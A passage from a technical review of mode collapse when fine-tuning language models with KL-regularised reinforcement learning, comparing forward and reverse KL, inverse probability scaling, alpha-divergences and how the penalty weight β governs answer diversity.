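The filtered model always scores highest. If it is unavailable, the best of the other three is the varied policy at β = 0.1, the lopsided one at β = 0.05 and the single answer at β = 0.01. The varied policy is by far the closest of the three to the filtered model, but at small β its 7% error rate lowers its score more than the variety it preserves raises it.

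Dymetman expects language models to face this choice because a model can easily memorise one correct answer, but has to coordinate its predictions at every token to spread probability correctly over all of them. He cites proofs that, for some simple checkers, no standard language model can match the filtered model. How often this happens with large models and ordinary checkers is unknown.

The experiment uses sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which pass if the first and last tokens match. About 35% of the base model's sequences pass. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the one before it, so its choice of the last token can't depend directly on the first. There are only 27 possible sequences, so every gradient could be computed exactly.

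At β = 0.5, the trained policy still used about 19 of the sequences. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by copying the previous token. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. At very small β, its total variation distance from the filtered model was about 0.67, although a policy in the same family could get within 0.37.

For a policy in this family to pass every time, the middle token must determine both of the others, so the policy can use at most three sequences. The policy with the lowest forward KL from the filtered model passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the base model. Most of the loss of variety is therefore necessary for accuracy in this family, although Dymetman concludes that the objective, rather than the family, causes the loss.

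The final step, from three sequences to one, has a different cause. A policy that always begins and ends with 0 can choose the middle token freely. If it gives 000, 010 and 020 in the base model's proportions, it passes every time and is closer to the base model than a policy that gives only 000, so it has a higher J at every β. Gradient ascent must therefore have stopped short of the best policy in the family when it produced a single sequence. Dymetman found the same problem after removing the memory restriction, which made the filtered model realisable. Training at small β still collapsed, though much less if it started from a policy trained at a larger β.

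### Common answers grow faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for this kind of failure. They consider a policy that chooses among outcomes with a softmax, which turns a set of adjustable scores (logits) into probabilities. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, the logit of outcome i rises at a rate of pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄), where pᵢ is its current probability and r̄ is the policy's average reward. For any two outcomes,

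d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢ(rᵢ − r̄) − pⱼ(rⱼ − r̄).

The factor pᵢ gives common outcomes an advantage. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10%, and a wrong answer the rest of the time. The average reward is 0.4, so the logits of the correct answers rise at rates of 0.18 and 0.06. Under the equation, the odds between them grow from 3 to 1 to about 8 to 1 when the model is right 90% of the time, and 24 to 1 when it is right 99%. If two correct answers start out equally likely, random sampling can put one ahead, and the same process then widens the gap.

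This collapse depends on the update rule as well as the objective, so Sinha and colleagues' claim that it is inevitable under expected reward, whatever the optimisation algorithm, is too strong. Their abstract describes a different rule, in which log odds change in proportion to the reward difference. Natural gradient ascent, which corrects for how strongly each logit affects the policy, follows that rule and leaves the odds between equally rewarded answers unchanged.

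A KL penalty opposes the drift, but only weakly when β is small. At β = 0.01, once the odds have moved from 3:1 to 24:1, the penalty favours the rarer answer by only 0.01 × log 8, or about 0.02, compared with a reward of 1 for being correct. The rarer answer's logit also moves slowly because its probability is low. Exact training would eventually return to the target, but perhaps not within a realistic number of steps.

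Inverse probability scaling counters the loss of diversity by dividing each outcome's reward rᵢ by its current probability pᵢ. Each logit then changes at a rate of rᵢ − pᵢ Σr, which is zero when probabilities are proportional to rewards. In practice, the method samples a group of responses and divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the group. A minimum frequency prevents rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards.

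They tested this version of GRPO on HypoSpace, where a language model has to find all the hypotheses that fit some data. The table gives the percentage of valid hypotheses found. FlowRL is an earlier method for matching a reward-based distribution.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| With inverse probability scaling | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

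These improvements are large, although the figure for causal graphs is the best from 15 combinations of group size and minimum frequency, whose results ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%. The method also did much better than the standard one at finding drug molecules, but that comparison is hard to trust because, on one task, the standard method had not found 100 good molecules after 5,000 evaluations, whereas it needed only about 1,400 in GX-Chen and colleagues' tests.

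The method depends on outcomes that recur. If every response in a group is different, as with stories or long proofs, they all have the same frequency and the scaling has no effect. To use the method on such tasks, developers would first need a way to decide which responses count as the same.

Inverse probability scaling is also a forward-KL method, although Sinha and colleagues do not present it that way. Its average update is

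Σ pᵢ · (rᵢ/pᵢ) · ∇log pᵢ = Σ rᵢ ∇log pᵢ,

which is the direction that reduces the forward KL from a target proportional to reward. It therefore changes both the target and the divergence, and its results can't show which change mattered more.

### Changing the divergence

Dymetman recounts that in 2021 Khalifa and colleagues used generative distributional control, the forward-KL method mentioned earlier, to target the filtered model. The method cannot sample from the target directly, so it samples from the learner and weights each response by π\*(y)/π(y). For the filtered model, a failing response has weight zero and a passing one has a weight proportional to π₀(y)/π(y). This resembles inverse probability scaling, with the reference probability in place of the reward. In the example with two correct answers, generative distributional control would keep their ratio at 3 to 1, while inverse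 probability scaling would make them equally likely.

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered model as the target but use a family of α-divergences that connects the two directions of KL:

D_α = (1 − Σ π(y)^α π\*(y)^(1−α)) / (α(1 − α)).

This divergence approaches forward KL as α approaches 0, and reverse KL as α approaches 1. In Dymetman's example, the varied policy with a 7% error rate has a divergence of 0.14 from the filtered model at α = 0.5, compared with 2.21 for the policy that gives one answer. At α = 0.9 the figures are 0.70 and 1.65. At α = 0.99 the single-answer policy has the lower divergence, at 1.61 compared with 7.00. Developers can therefore use α to set how much error they will accept for the sake of variety.

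Kruszewski and colleagues tested the method on proving theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The method achieved the best coverage of those they compared, and lower values of α gave more diversity but less precision. Because they varied the divergence while keeping the target fixed, their results are better evidence that the direction of the divergence matters than a comparison that changes both. The results also fit Dymetman's account, in which a learner that falls short of the filtered model has to trade errors against variety.

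*Beyond Mode Collapse* adds a term to the GRPO loss that pulls the policy towards a target distribution over each group of sampled responses, with probabilities proportional to exp(reward/temperature). On combinatorial problems such as route planning, the method raised a solution-quality score from 40.1% to 43.9% in text and from 38.4% to 43.1% with images. It also improved mathematics scores by 2.0%.

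The paper attributes these gains to approximating forward KL, but the added term is a squared error. It also covers only the responses in the group, so, unlike forward KL, it can't penalise the learner for never sampling a good answer. The term also uses the average log probability per token. Suppose two equally good 100-token answers have averages of −0.2 and −0.3. The first is about 22,000 times as likely under the model, but the method's group distribution assigns them about 52% and 48%, so the added term hardly corrects the imbalance. The quality scores show that the method helps to find better solutions, but they don't measure how varied those solutions are.

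### Forward and reverse penalties compared

Other experiments change only the penalty that keeps the learner near the reference. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using a reference policy whose weights were a moving average of the learner's. Average accuracy over seven datasets was 42.3% with a forward-KL penalty and 36.4% with a reverse-KL penalty, and the forward penalty kept the policy more random for most of training. Adding a term that encourages randomness raised accuracy with the reverse penalty to 42.5% and left accuracy with the forward penalty almost unchanged at 42.4%. The amount of randomness therefore seems to explain the gap better than the direction of KL does.

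*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* keeps the reverse KL but accounts for each token's effect on the penalty at later tokens. In the paper's main large-model test on mathematics, this gave a higher pass@16 and a more random policy than the usual penalties in the loss, so coverage can improve without changing the direction of the KL.

The same β also has different effects under forward-KL and reverse-KL penalties. For the two stories with rewards 0.1 apart, a forward penalty gives target odds of 20 to 1 at β = 0.01, while a reverse penalty gives those odds at β = 0.033. A comparison at equal β can therefore favour one direction only because it restrains the learner more. A fairer test would tune β separately for each penalty and compare diversity at the same accuracy.

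### How much diversity the penalty preserves

Korbak, Perez and Buckley argued that a KL penalty prevents collapse by giving the model a whole distribution to match. These results don't affect their derivation, but the derivation doesn't guarantee useful variety. When β is small and rewards are graded, the target distribution can be almost as concentrated as the collapsed one they wanted to avoid. When rewards are pass-or-fail, the target keeps the reference policy's relative probabilities among correct answers, including any strong preference for one of them, but training may not reach that target.

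It is still useful to separate modelling, which defines the target distribution, from inference, which trains the policy to match it. If the target has too little variety, a better optimiser will only match that narrow target more closely, so developers need to change β, the reward or the reference policy. If the target is varied but the trained policy is not, they need a more capable policy, a different divergence or a better training procedure. They can often tell these cases apart by sampling two responses and comparing their odds under the trained policy with their odds under the target formula. This requires only the rewards, β and the probabilities that the trained and reference policies assign to each response.

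When rewards are graded, developers can also use the formula to choose β. Suppose they consider a reward difference of 0.1 unimportant and want it to change the odds by no more than a factor of 3. They then need a β of at least 0.1/log 3, or about 0.09. At that value, scoring a full point lower still reduces a response's odds by a factor of about 59,000, so developers can keep variety among responses with similar rewards without tolerating bad ones.
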